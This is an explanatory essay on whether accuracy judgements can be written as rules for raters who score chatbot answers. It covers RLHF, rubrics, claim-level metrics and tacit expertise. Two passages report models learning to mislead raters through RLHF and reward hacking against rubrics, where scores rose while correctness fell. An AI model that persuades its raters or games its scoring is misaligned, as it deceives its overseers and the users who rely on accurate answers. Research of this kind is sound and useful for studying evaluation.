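# Can Human Judgements of Factual Accuracy Be Written Down as Rules for Raters?

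## What it means to codify a judgement of accuracy

Companies that run search engines and chatbots pay people, called raters, to judge what those systems produce. Raters usually follow rater guidelines, which are written instructions on what to judge, how to judge it and on what scale. They often judge accuracy. Codifying a judgement of accuracy means writing down how a competent person reaches it, so that someone else can follow the instructions and reach the same verdict.

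Some of these verdicts are used only to evaluate a system, but others are used for training, where a weakness in the instructions can lead a model to make the same error repeatedly. Leading laboratories still rely on people for part of this work. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* (2025) lists human annotation among the data sources of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, alongside web crawling, licensing, the company's own products and model-generated text. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, mentions workers who help improve the models "through preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing".

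### From a rating to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a certain food supplement prevents bone fractures in older people, and the chatbot writes two answers. Using the guidelines, a rater either labels each answer (accurate, partly accurate, inaccurate) or records which is better. If several raters judge the same pair, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. The developer then trains a reward model on many such records to predict the score a rater would give an unrated answer. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes its simplest form in the same four steps: ranking, aggregation, reward model and fine-tuning.

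The reward model is there because a chatbot in training produces far more answers than people could read. Touvron and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, their account of how Meta trained an early chat model, wrote that a reward model learns patterns in the annotators' preferences and "can then automate preference decisions". The last step of training usually maximises a quantity that Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write in roughly this form:

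E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, and E[r(x, y)] the average reward. The second term measures how much the probabilities that the model in training, π, gives to different answers differ from those of a reference copy, π_ref, and β sets the penalty for that difference. The formula has no term for truth, so an answer's accuracy affects training only to the extent that it affected what raters recorded and what the reward model learned from those records.

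*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward. The oracle reward is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer, and establishing it typically takes experts working without a time limit. The human reward is the rating that developers collect in practice, usually from people in a hurry. The proxy reward is an automatic imitation of those ratings, used in training. Errors can enter when people rate the answers or when the proxy imitates their ratings.

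The four steps are a simplification. In the pipeline that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents as standard, developers first fine-tune the model on example answers, and in production they keep revising the ratings, the policies and the reward model. Some methods have no reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that direct alignment algorithms adjust the chatbot straight from the preference records. A language model, called an AI rater, can also replace the human rater. In all of these variations, somebody still has to decide what counts as a better answer.

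What a rater's verdict represents depends on how the developer sets up the work. In what Coyne calls extension, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers may overrule them at will. In evidence, the raters know something or can find it out, so their disagreement gives the designers a reason to reconsider. (A third arrangement, authority, treats raters as representatives of the public, which has little bearing on whether a statement is true.) The wording of the instructions can favour one arrangement over another. "Which best fits company policy?" favours extension, while "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" favours evidence. The way raters are checked can also favour one arrangement. A developer who scores raters against gold labels, which are verdicts that the designers or their experts have fixed beforehand,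 is treating the raters as an extension of those experts. Codified rules mostly belong to extension. The drawback for accuracy is that if a gold label is wrong, a rater who follows the rules perfectly will reproduce the mistake.

### Why accuracy is hard to rate

Often the rater does not know the answer. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, works from the assumption that the model has more expertise in the task than the people judging it. Its example is code, where a judge may be unable to tell from reading a program whether it will run or what it will do. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) write in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that as AI systems overtake people in many fields, the humans giving feedback "can no longer evaluate whether AI outputs are correct, helpful, or safe". This is too broad, since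 most people can still check a date or the name of a capital city. It is more accurate for the specialist questions on which a correct answer is worth most.

Raters can sometimes look up what they don't know, but this takes time. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied the long research reports that AI agents now write from many sources. It estimated that checking a single claim can take up to several hours, and a report may contain hundreds of claims. The researchers recruited PhD-level specialists, each with at least one first-author, peer-reviewed paper in the relevant field, and let them choose the reports they felt surest about. The researchers also hid some claims whose status they already knew among those to be checked, and the specialists judged 60.8% of these correctly. Four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so much of the shortfall probably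 comes from errors the specialists missed. Carelessness is a poor explanation, because the specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that full pay depended on passing them.

A model also writes false sentences with the same grammar, confidence and apparent precision as true ones. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds in which people evaluated answers from several anonymised models, using scoring scales at first and checklists later. The evaluators often treated correctness, relevance and grounding in sources as one criterion. As the tasks grew denser, they relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong but well-formed answers as credible. The study rests partly on observers' notes, so it is better evidence for how such mistakes happen than for how often.

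Relying on surface cues can be sensible in ordinary life. UK AISI points out that people can judge how far to trust an expert from tone, confidence and crispness, even when they lack the expertise themselves. It considers whether a comparable signal exists for AI models an open research question. Until someone finds one, a rater who judges a model as they would a human expert is relying on cues that training may have polished.

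### Guidelines for every prompt, rubrics for one

Developers write their criteria at two levels. Guidelines apply to every prompt a rater sees, so they have to be general. For example, they may tell raters to check the main claims against reliable sources and mark the answer down if a central claim is false. A rubric is a list of separate criteria, often weighted, that a rater or an AI model uses to score an answer. In current training work, a rubric often covers only one prompt. Shan and Shao treat guidelines and rubrics as the same kind of object at different degrees of specificity, with rubrics for a whole field, such as medicine, in between.

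For the question about the supplement, a specialist might write three criteria: the answer states that large trials found no reduction in fractures (weight 5), it says that people with a deficiency are a separate case (weight 2), and it recommends a dose above the safe limit (weight −3, since this is a fault). *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) adds up the weights of the positive criteria an answer meets and the negative criteria it avoids, then divides by the sum of all the weights, ignoring minus signs throughout. An answer that reports the trials correctly, leaves out deficiency and recommends no dangerous dose scores (5 + 0 + 3) / 10, or 0.8.

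Shan and Shao's notation is convenient, but it doesn't distinguish a guideline, which describes how to find out whether a claim is true, from a rubric for one prompt, which can state what was found. This difference matters for accuracy. The specialist who wrote the first criterion had already read the trials, so whoever scores the answer only has to check whether it includes the statement. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) formally describes the limiting case, in which the rubric has only one criterion, a match with a known correct answer, as in a sum or a test that a program must pass.

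The drawbacks are that someone has to do the specialist's work again for each new prompt, and that the rubric covers only what its writer thought of. If the answer that scored 0.8 also gave a false account of how the supplement acts on bone, it would still score 0.8, because no criterion covers that.

### Three tests of written rules

Some of what experts rely on may be impossible to write down. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell", and these are usually called tacit knowledge. For example, people can recognise a friend's face at a glance, but any description they could give of it would fit millions of strangers.

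Even what experts can write down is not usable by every reader. Kimble (2013), in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*, takes from economists the definition of codification as turning knowledge into information, but argues that a message that completely explained its own use would need a codebook, which would need another codebook. In practice, readers fill the gap with what they already know. An instruction to consult reliable sources is therefore useful to someone who can tell which sources in the field are reliable, but of little use to anyone else.

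So "can this judgement be written down?" is really several questions, and a set of rules may do well on one of them and badly on another. Three tests keep them apart:

1. The rules reproduce expert verdicts. People who know the subject, applying the rules as written, reach the verdicts that experts reach without them.
2. The rules let a non-expert reach those verdicts, in the time the job allows.
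3. The rules stay right when a developer trains a model against them. Answers that score well after training are still answers that experts would call accurate.

In the supplement example, suppose that a few small early trials found a benefit and later, larger ones found none. A specialist writes this rule: mark the answer inaccurate if it gives a trial more weight than the trial's design deserves. Other specialists who apply the rule reach the same verdicts they would have reached without it, so it passes the first test. But it fails the second, because it doesn't explain how to decide what weight a design deserves, and a rater without medical training therefore cannot apply it.

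The specialist tries again with a rule that an answer is accurate if every claimed effect comes with a link to a published trial whose summary reports that effect. Anyone who reads carefully can apply it in a few minutes. Suppose the chatbot's errors at this stage are mostly invented or misreported trials. Raters using the rule catch these errors and reach the same verdicts as specialists, so the rule passes both tests. The developer then trains the chatbot to satisfy the rule. An easy way to score well is to find one published trial that agrees with each claim, and the small early trials are enough for that. The answers now link to genuine papers but reach a wrong conclusion, and raters following the same rule approve answers that specialists would reject. Huang and colleagues object to citation checks on similar grounds, because support from a text differs from scientific consensus and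 a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

The first test needs a standard to compare with, and the 60.8% result suggests that an expert's unaided first verdict is an unreliable one. In the same study, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose over four rounds to 90.9% when they judged disputes between the existing verdict and an AI agent's evidence for a different one. An expert verdict is therefore more likely to be worth codifying if somebody has challenged it with evidence than if it was given at a first reading.

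Wen and colleagues gave an early warning about the third test. They trained a small language model by RLHF to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, then gave people three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. With a reward model built from general chatbot preferences, human approval rose by 9.4 percentage points while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% after. The passages ran to about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), more than most people can read in three minutes, so the raters had to depend heavily on the model's argument. The setting was harsh, but it was a reasonably fair picture of hurried rating work. The raters had no detailed written criteria, so the study shows a failure of human approval without them.

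Mahmoud and colleagues have since found a similar failure where the criteria were explicit. They trained a small model on medical questions, using a strong AI grader to score each answer against that question's rubric. Three leading AI models then compared the answers from before and after training. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but their factual correctness had dropped by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale. Researchers call it reward hacking when a score rises while the thing it was meant to measure gets worse. The judges were AI models too, but on single criteria they agreed with human experts about as well as human graders usually agree with each other.

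Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the gap to what people find easy to write down. In a sample of the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to whether an answer contained something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, and only 8.6% went to whether statements were true or unwanted material was absent. A specialist can list the facts that belong in a good answer much more easily than all the ways an answer might mislead. The explanation is plausible but rests on correlations, since the researchers have not yet tested whether changing the weights, or adding criteria for specific errors, would close the gap.

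## Deciding what counts as an accurate answer

The writer of a guideline has to define accuracy before anyone can rate it, and can choose from at least four definitions. An answer can count as accurate if it is true, if a cited source supports it, if it agrees with expert consensus, or if it matches a reference answer written beforehand. An answer that meets one of these definitions can fail another.

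Suppose a patient takes lisinopril and a diuretic (a drug that makes the body shed salt and water) for high blood pressure, and asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back. The chatbot says that ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory painkiller, that it works by reducing the body's production of prostaglandins, and that it can raise blood pressure, weaken the effect of lisinopril and irritate the stomach. All five claims are true, but the answer doesn't mention that the three drugs together can damage the kidneys.

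### Four definitions of accuracy

Telling raters to "mark the answer accurate if it is true" gives them the right goal but no method, and raters who don't know the answer may judge it by how well it reads. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of long factual answers, planted errors in one answer of each pair and asked three non-experts which they preferred. On average, the non-experts called 18% of the pairs a tie. In the rest, they chose the answer without planted errors 76.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The answers in a pair also differed in other ways, so the non-experts may sometimes have preferred the answer with planted errors for another reason.

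One way to define accuracy is by whether a source supports the claim, which a rater can often check without knowing the subject. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives an influential early version of this definition, called Attributable to Identified Sources. A statement s is attributable to a source P if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s". The definition deliberately leaves the quality of the source to other measures, so a rater applying it would pass a false claim copied faithfully from a bad web page and fail a true claim that is not on the page.

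Developers can keep out bad sources by naming a trusted one in advance. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) checked AI-written biographies against English Wikipedia. A true claim could still fail if Wikipedia didn't mention it. For example, a search-based chatbot's claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities was judged "not supported" because his Wikipedia page didn't mention any donations, but that omission is weak evidence that he made none.

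Where sources conflict, a guideline can require agreement with expert consensus, as Google's instructions to search raters do. Raters can then look up the consensus, if somebody has written it down. In medicine, specialists do this in systematic reviews, for which they gather the studies on a question, appraise them and state a joint conclusion. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, tested AI research agents on questions from the Cochrane database, a respected collection of such reviews. Cochrane re-examines the literature every two years, so a claim based on a newer trial can be right and still contradict the review. Many fields have nothing comparable, so raters there need expertise just to work out who the experts are and whether they agree.

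With a reference answer, the rater only has to compare two texts, and this seems to be easier. In Jung and colleagues' study, two experts agreed on 83.2% of judgements about whether an AI's conclusion covered a given fact from the Cochrane authors' conclusion. They agreed on only 69.1% when they judged whether the review supported or contradicted a claim the AI had made. (Judging support involved three labels and judging coverage two, but the gap remains after a correction for chance.)

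This definition is weak because a good answer may contain true claims that the reference lacks, and the reference may be poor. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators check the human-written reference summaries in a widely used collection of news articles. Of the summaries that annotators could understand, only 54.1% were fully attributable to the article, compared with 99.4% for a program that copied its summaries from the article. An answer that closely matched one of those references could easily have failed the source test.

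### Rating one claim at a time

Long answers usually mix true and false statements. Min and colleagues counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information in each sentence that ChatGPT wrote for them in 2023, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Claim-level rating deals with this by judging each statement separately. People did much of this work in the early studies, but language models now usually do all of it.

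The rater starts by splitting the answer into short claims. For example, "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken lisinopril" becomes two claims. A rater who judges a compound claim as a whole can miss a false part because the evidence supports the others. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how an automatic checker makes this mistake when the evidence strongly supports two parts out of three. Claims can also be split too finely. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) criticises an earlier method that turned one statement about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place", all of which would count towards the score.

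Each claim then has to make sense alone, so "it can weaken its effect" becomes "ibuprofen can weaken the effect of lisinopril". Rashkin and colleagues asked raters whether they understood the text before showing them the source, because people who can see the source may use it to fill gaps in the text.

Next, the rater drops claims that nobody can check. Song and colleagues keep only claims that describe a single event or state in the world, with the details needed to identify it, and ignore opinions, advice and fiction. This suits encyclopaedic text, but the main purpose of a medical answer is often to give advice. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) ran Song and colleagues' method on 300 chatbot-style rewrites of doctors' replies to patients, and it extracted no claims from 44 of them. Their own method turns instructions into statements that a rater can compare with the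 medical literature.

The rater then looks for evidence, which has to fit the individual claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting claims into parts raised an automatic checker's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across the labels) by about five percentage points on a dataset where each part came with its own evidence. Splitting lowered it by about five points on another dataset, where the parts had no evidence of their own.

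The rater then uses the evidence to label the claim as supported, contradicted or neither. Raters often choose "neither". Song and colleagues had three people check 320 claims against search results. The checkers found 55% supported, under 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. The researchers then merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category. Most of the claims in that category were therefore inconclusive, and many of those may be true.

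Finally, somebody has to combine the labels into one result. FActScore is the share of an answer's claims that the source supports, averaged over every answer the model gave. Rashkin and colleagues use a stricter rule, under which one unsupported part fails the whole text. Suppose an answer makes nine supported claims and recommends a tenfold overdose in the tenth. FActScore gives it 0.9, which is too high for such dangerous advice, while the stricter rule fails it. FActScore is more sensible for a long biography with one wrong date.

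Because the score is a share, it also depends on how the splitting went. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues scored their 300 medical answers with three splitting methods, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the checker each time:

| Splitting method | Claims per answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 32% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 70% |
| VERISCORE | 3.9 | 82% |

The VERISCORE figure leaves out the answers from which that method extracted no claims. In a hand check of three answers, only 14 of the 75 claims extracted by FActScore's method were valid. One sentence said that *if* the tests were rare, the doctors might recommend a specialist, but the method extracted the claim that the tests are rare. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) had already reported that FActScore was sensitive to the splitting method, and the problem matters more now that developers also build training rewards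 from claim scores. Bad splitting can also raise a score. *DecMetrics* (2025) points out that if the splitter corrects a wrong birth date, the error isn't counted.

More careful methods avoid many of these faults. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misstated the original and 13 that made no sense on their own. Jung and colleagues added a step that restores missing conditions and comparisons, and two doctors judged 96.4% of the resulting 469 medical claims faithful to the source sentence. *TriQua* (2026) keeps qualifiers attached to the statement they modify and counts the statement and each qualifier as separate units. These choices still change the number of units a score is divided by, so scores from different splitting methods are barely comparable.

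### Precision, recall and F1@K

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that are true or, in practice, supported by the evidence. FActScore measures only this. A developer who looks at precision alone will favour models that say little, because precision falls as answers get longer. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the fall mainly to models using up the facts they know most reliably.

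Factual recall is the share of the claims an answer should contain that it does contain. For an open question nobody can list all of those claims, so Song and colleagues, following earlier work, use a target number, K. If an answer makes N claims and the evidence supports S of them, then:

precision P = S / N

recall R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. With K = 10, an answer that makes ten claims, eight of them true, has precision and recall of 0.8 and scores 0.80. An answer that makes three claims, all true, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.3, and scores 0.46.

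K is a convention, and researchers set it differently. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims in the tested models' answers to questions of the same kind. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, while *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats K as the number of facts a user wants. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) also counts false claims towards recall, which would raise the ten-claim answer's score from 0.80 to 0.89. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) drops K and reports the number of supported claims, on the grounds that one constant cannot represent how many claims a complete answer needs.

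A more serious problem is that K takes no account of which claims an answer makes. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, return to a list of facts. Their system extracts facts from documents retrieved for the question, and a language model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and again for how central it is to the topic. Recall is the weighted share of those facts that the answer covers. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) similarly focuses on errors in the important claims. Accounting for importance is an improvement, but deciding what is important takes expert judgement, and on a specialist question this may be the hardest judgement in the process.

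### Scoring the ibuprofen answer

Ibuprofen reduces prostaglandins, which help keep blood flowing into the kidneys' filters. Lisinopril lowers the pressure inside the filters, and a diuretic can leave less fluid in the circulation. Together, the three drugs can cause acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Pharmacists call this combination the "triple whammy".

Suppose that the chatbot's answer links to a medicines page that supports all five claims and carries the kidney warning further down. Suppose also that a pharmacist has written a reference answer containing four facts: ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, it can weaken lisinopril, it can damage the kidneys when taken with lisinopril and a diuretic, and the patient should therefore speak to a doctor or pharmacist before taking it. Claim-level rating then gives these results:

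| Definition | What the rater checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True | Whether each claim is true | 5 of 5 |
| Supported by a cited source | Whether the linked page supports each claim | 5 of 5 |
| Consistent with expert consensus | Whether each claim agrees with medical guidance | 5 of 5 |
| Matches a reference answer | Whether the answer contains each of the four reference facts | 2 of 4 |

F1@K doesn't expose the problem either. If K is 5, the answer's precision and recall are both 1, so it gets a perfect score.

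A pharmacist would fail the answer because it leaves out the kidney risk, the most important thing to say about adding ibuprofen, even though the patient named both medicines. The omission shows up only because the writer of the reference answer had already thought of that risk, and even then a score of 2 out of 4 makes a dangerous answer look mediocre. Weighting the facts helps, since recall drops from 0.5 to 0.2 if the pharmacist gives the four facts weights of 1, 1, 5 and 3.

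Raters who judged the answer as a whole might also reject it. Under Rashkin and colleagues' instructions, a text is not fully attributable if it misrepresents the source by leaving out important context. To apply that rule here, a rater would have to read the whole medicines page and realise that the warning concerned this patient, which is close to what the pharmacist does.

### What splitting discards

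Omissions like this also occur outside medicine. Min and colleagues describe a short AI-written biography of Mary I of England that scored well on precision but didn't explain how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

Splitting an answer into claims also removes emphasis. A warning produces the same claim whether it opens the answer or follows three paragraphs of reassurance, although a hurried reader may see it only in the first case. True claims can also imply something false when they appear together. "Many people with high blood pressure take ibuprofen" and "you can buy it without a prescription" together suggest that ibuprofen is safe for this patient, which neither sentence states. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators rate whole summaries because of a related problem. Two passages that are each faithful to an article can misreport what happened if they are in the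 wrong order.

Raters can judge how confident an answer sounds only if the splitter keeps the words that express that confidence. Cochrane conclusions state how certain the evidence is. "Low-certainty evidence suggests that the drug reduces pain" is a different claim from "the drug reduces pain", and a rater who receives only the shorter version cannot tell whether the answer was suitably cautious.

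The method works badly for disputed facts. FActScore assumes that nobody could argue about whether the source supports a claim, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they roughly meet these assumptions, and they advise against using the score for debatable subjects. In Song and colleagues' two-label version, a claim with good evidence on both sides gets the same "unsupported" label as a made-up claim.

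Whether a statement is true can also change over time. Rashkin and colleagues attach a time to every statement, because a sentence like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 and is true now. Unless a guideline gives a date, one rater may judge an old answer by what people knew when the model wrote it and another by what they know today.

### Asking for features and asking for a verdict

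Claim-level rating assumes that the verdict on a whole answer can be calculated from the labels on its claims. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested an assumption of this kind with four invented rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and a policy for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal, and anything with any of them broke the rule. The researchers collected 2,000 images or comments for each rule and recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

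For each item, twenty people who had not seen the rule reported only which features were present, and the researchers worked out from their replies whether the item broke the rule. Another twenty saw the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their judgement.

People found more violations when they reported features than when they judged the rule, although logically both procedures should give the same result. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. The labels differed significantly on 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals, and on 63.3% of the meals whose features people disagreed about most. Telling the people who reported features what the judgement was about (for example, that the clothes were for an office or school) did not remove the difference.

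The gap carried over into AI models trained on the feature reports. They predicted too many violations, and their accuracy fell by about as much as it did when 20 to 40% noise was added to the training labels. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistaken verdict could harm someone.

That leniency may not extend to chatbot answers, where no one is accused of anything. The features were also partly matters of opinion, so the gap may be smaller for questions such as whether a date is right. But accuracy guidelines include vague features too, such as whether a claim is "central" or a source "reliable". Verdicts that a developer calculates from labels on such features might differ from those the same raters would give if asked directly whether the answer was accurate. The calculated verdicts can also be too lenient, as in the ibuprofen example, where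 the calculation passes an answer that a pharmacist would fail.

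## Getting experts to state how they judge

A pharmacist would spot what is missing from the ibuprofen answer, but a guideline writer needs to know how she does it. If she says that she always checks what else a patient is taking, the writer can turn that into an instruction. But she may say only that the answer looked incomplete, which gives raters no instruction to follow. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have disagreed since the 1950s about how often better questions would draw a usable rule from an expert who gives such a vague reply.

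### Why experts may be unable to explain

In *The Tacit Dimension*, the chemist turned philosopher Polanyi made the best-known case for pessimism about whether experts can state how they judge. In an earlier article, he used the way attention works to explain why we know things we cannot tell. People can describe what they attend to directly, but they are often unsure about what they rely on while attending to something else. A cancer specialist who reads a claim about a new drug attends to whether the claim is right. She may rely on the size of the effect, the wording and her memory of similar trials without attending to any of them. If she stops to examine one of these cues, she is no longer judging the claim, and the cue may mean little by itself. An expert who explains a verdict afterwards may therefore be constructing a plausible explanation rather than reporting how she reached it.

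The essay *tacit knowledge* (2020) defines tacit knowledge as whatever is not "tellable", so what counts as tacit depends on what counts as telling. A doctor who cannot define a suspicious claim may still be able to point to twenty examples, which an interviewer can use.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could state but haven't, because nobody asked, they want to keep it secret, or they don't realise the listener lacks it. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part in that community's life. Collins's example is cycling in traffic, which depends on local habits about who gives way. In the 1970s he had studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new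 type of laser, and found that none succeeded from published articles alone and that they needed contact with somebody who had already built one. Some of the knowledge they lacked was relational, because the original builders had left out details they didn't realise were important.

Judging the accuracy of a written answer takes almost no somatic knowledge, although reading an X-ray might. Much of the knowledge it does take is relational. A statistician can easily explain why "halves the risk" misleads when the risk was one in a million, but she may never write this down for raters because all her colleagues know it. The rest is mostly collective knowledge of which agencies and journals a field trusts, whether it regards a question as settled, and what ordinary readers will take a sentence to imply. Specialists keep up with these things by talking to one another, and a written list of them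 goes out of date.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) offers a small example from Community Notes, a system on the social network X that lets users attach corrections to posts and rate each other's corrections. Raters tended to prefer notes written by a language model to those written by people, apparently because the model's notes had better sources and more neutral wording. But the model sometimes found a factual problem and missed the social cues that determined whether the post needed a correction. The finding is exploratory, but it fits Collins's distinction, because looking up a fact and citing it well is easy to describe, while knowing that nobody will take a post literally depends on familiarity with its readers.

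Raters would need judgement even if an expert stated the rules perfectly. Kant observed in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that a rule for applying rules would itself need applying, and Wittgenstein later made a similar argument about following any rule. For example, a guideline might tell raters to fail an answer if a central claim is false. If they ask what "central" means, the guideline's writer can add that a claim is central if the reader would act differently without it. The raters can then ask which reader, and what counts as acting differently.

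This argument is sound but proves less than it seems to. Drivers stop at red lights without a rule for interpreting the rule because they have all had much the same training. Readers of Kimble's codebooks likewise use what they already know to interpret the rules. We can't tell from the argument how much a given group of raters knows, which is a practical question.

Engineers met these difficulties when they built expert systems, programs popular in the 1970s and 1980s that reasoned from hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. Getting the rules from specialists was so slow that the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum called it the bottleneck in building these systems. When engineers asked for rules directly, specialists tended to recite textbook principles, then add exceptions after seeing the program apply those principles to a real case.

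Researchers at Stanford made more progress by starting from mistakes. Their program MYCIN recommended antibiotics for serious infections. A companion program, TEIRESIAS, displayed the rules that had led to a wrong conclusion so that a doctor could identify which one was missing or faulty. In a blind comparison published in 1979, outside specialists approved MYCIN's treatments for meningitis at least as often as those chosen by Stanford's doctors. So the rules captured a good deal of specialist judgement, though only for one small part of medicine and after years of work. A doctor still had to examine the patient and type in the findings.

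### When a formula does better than the expert

Psychologists had meanwhile collected evidence that expert judgement was simpler than experts believed. Paul Meehl, a practising therapist, reviewed studies that compared clinicians with a statistical formula at predicting, for example, who would complete a training course or break parole. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he reported that the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in nearly every comparison.

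Lewis Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) built formulas to imitate individual experts. The experts were clinical psychologists who had read patients' scores on a personality test and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to match that psychologist's judgements as closely as possible. When he compared the results with the patients' actual diagnoses, most of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated, although they had been fitted only to those psychologists' judgements.

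An equation from the study of judgement, usually called the lens model equation, shows how this can happen:

r = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²)

All the terms are correlations, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The judge's accuracy is r. R_s is how closely a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the judge's verdicts, R_e is how closely the best possible weighted sum predicts the truth, and G is how closely the two sums agree. C is positive if the judge's departures from the first sum tend to be in the right direction, and zero if they are random.

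The formula that imitates the judge has an accuracy of G · R_e. If C is zero, the judge's own accuracy is G · R_e · R_s, and R_s is always below 1 for a real person. With G = 0.8, R_e = 0.5 and R_s = 0.75, the formula's accuracy is 0.40 and the judge's is 0.30. The judge is less accurate because she is inconsistent. She may weigh the same test score differently when she is tired or has just seen an unusual patient, while the formula applies her average policy every time.

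The equation also shows that the expert should be more accurate than her formula when C is large enough. In the same example, a C of 0.3 is enough, because it raises her accuracy to about 0.47. C therefore measures, among other things, how much valid tacit knowledge the formula leaves out. C must have been small for most of Goldberg's psychologists.

Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that the exact weights mattered little. Formulas that gave every cue the same weight predicted better than the experts, and so did formulas with random weights, provided each cue counted in the right direction. Experts writing a rubric therefore probably don't need to spend long deciding whether a criterion deserves a weight of 4 or 5.

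The usual reply is that experts had already done the hard part by choosing the cues, deciding whether each one raised or lowered the prediction, and describing each patient or student in numbers. Dawes accepted this and thought people were good at selecting and coding information but bad at combining it. Goldberg's psychologists started from test scores, so the coding was done before they began judging.

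Most of the work in judging accuracy is coding, which here means deciding which claims are false and which are central. A developer can easily write a formula that fails an answer with a false central claim and deducts a little for each minor error, but the formula is useless until someone has made those decisions. Meehl also described a case that formulas handle badly. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Such facts are rare in predictions about parole but common in specialist questions, where one detail about a patient, a contract or a bridge can make a generally correct answer wrong.

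Experts may also be confident about things they have had no chance to learn. Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein had studied how experienced firefighters make good decisions in seconds. They tried to settle their differences in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They agreed that intuition deserves trust when the situation contains regular cues to what will happen and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, while people who pick stocks or forecast distant political events do not. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether she is right.

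By this standard, a pharmacist's sense that two drugs shouldn't be taken together is worth asking her to explain, since she checks such combinations daily and learns of her mistakes from colleagues and databases. A nutritionist's sense that a disputed diet works is less trustworthy, because the evidence that would confirm or correct it may take decades to arrive. However carefully a guideline writer turns the nutritionist's judgement into a rule, the rule may only record a prejudice.

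### Questions that work better than "what are your rules?"

Experts tend to answer abstract questions with textbook principles, so interviewers usually give them something to judge. In the most direct method, thinking aloud, an expert checks an answer while saying whatever comes to mind, and an analyst records what she notices, what she looks up and where she changes her mind. The analyst then drafts rules from the recording and tries them on new answers. This works well for deliberate steps such as consulting a database, but if Polanyi was right about attention, it will miss cues that the expert uses without attending to them.

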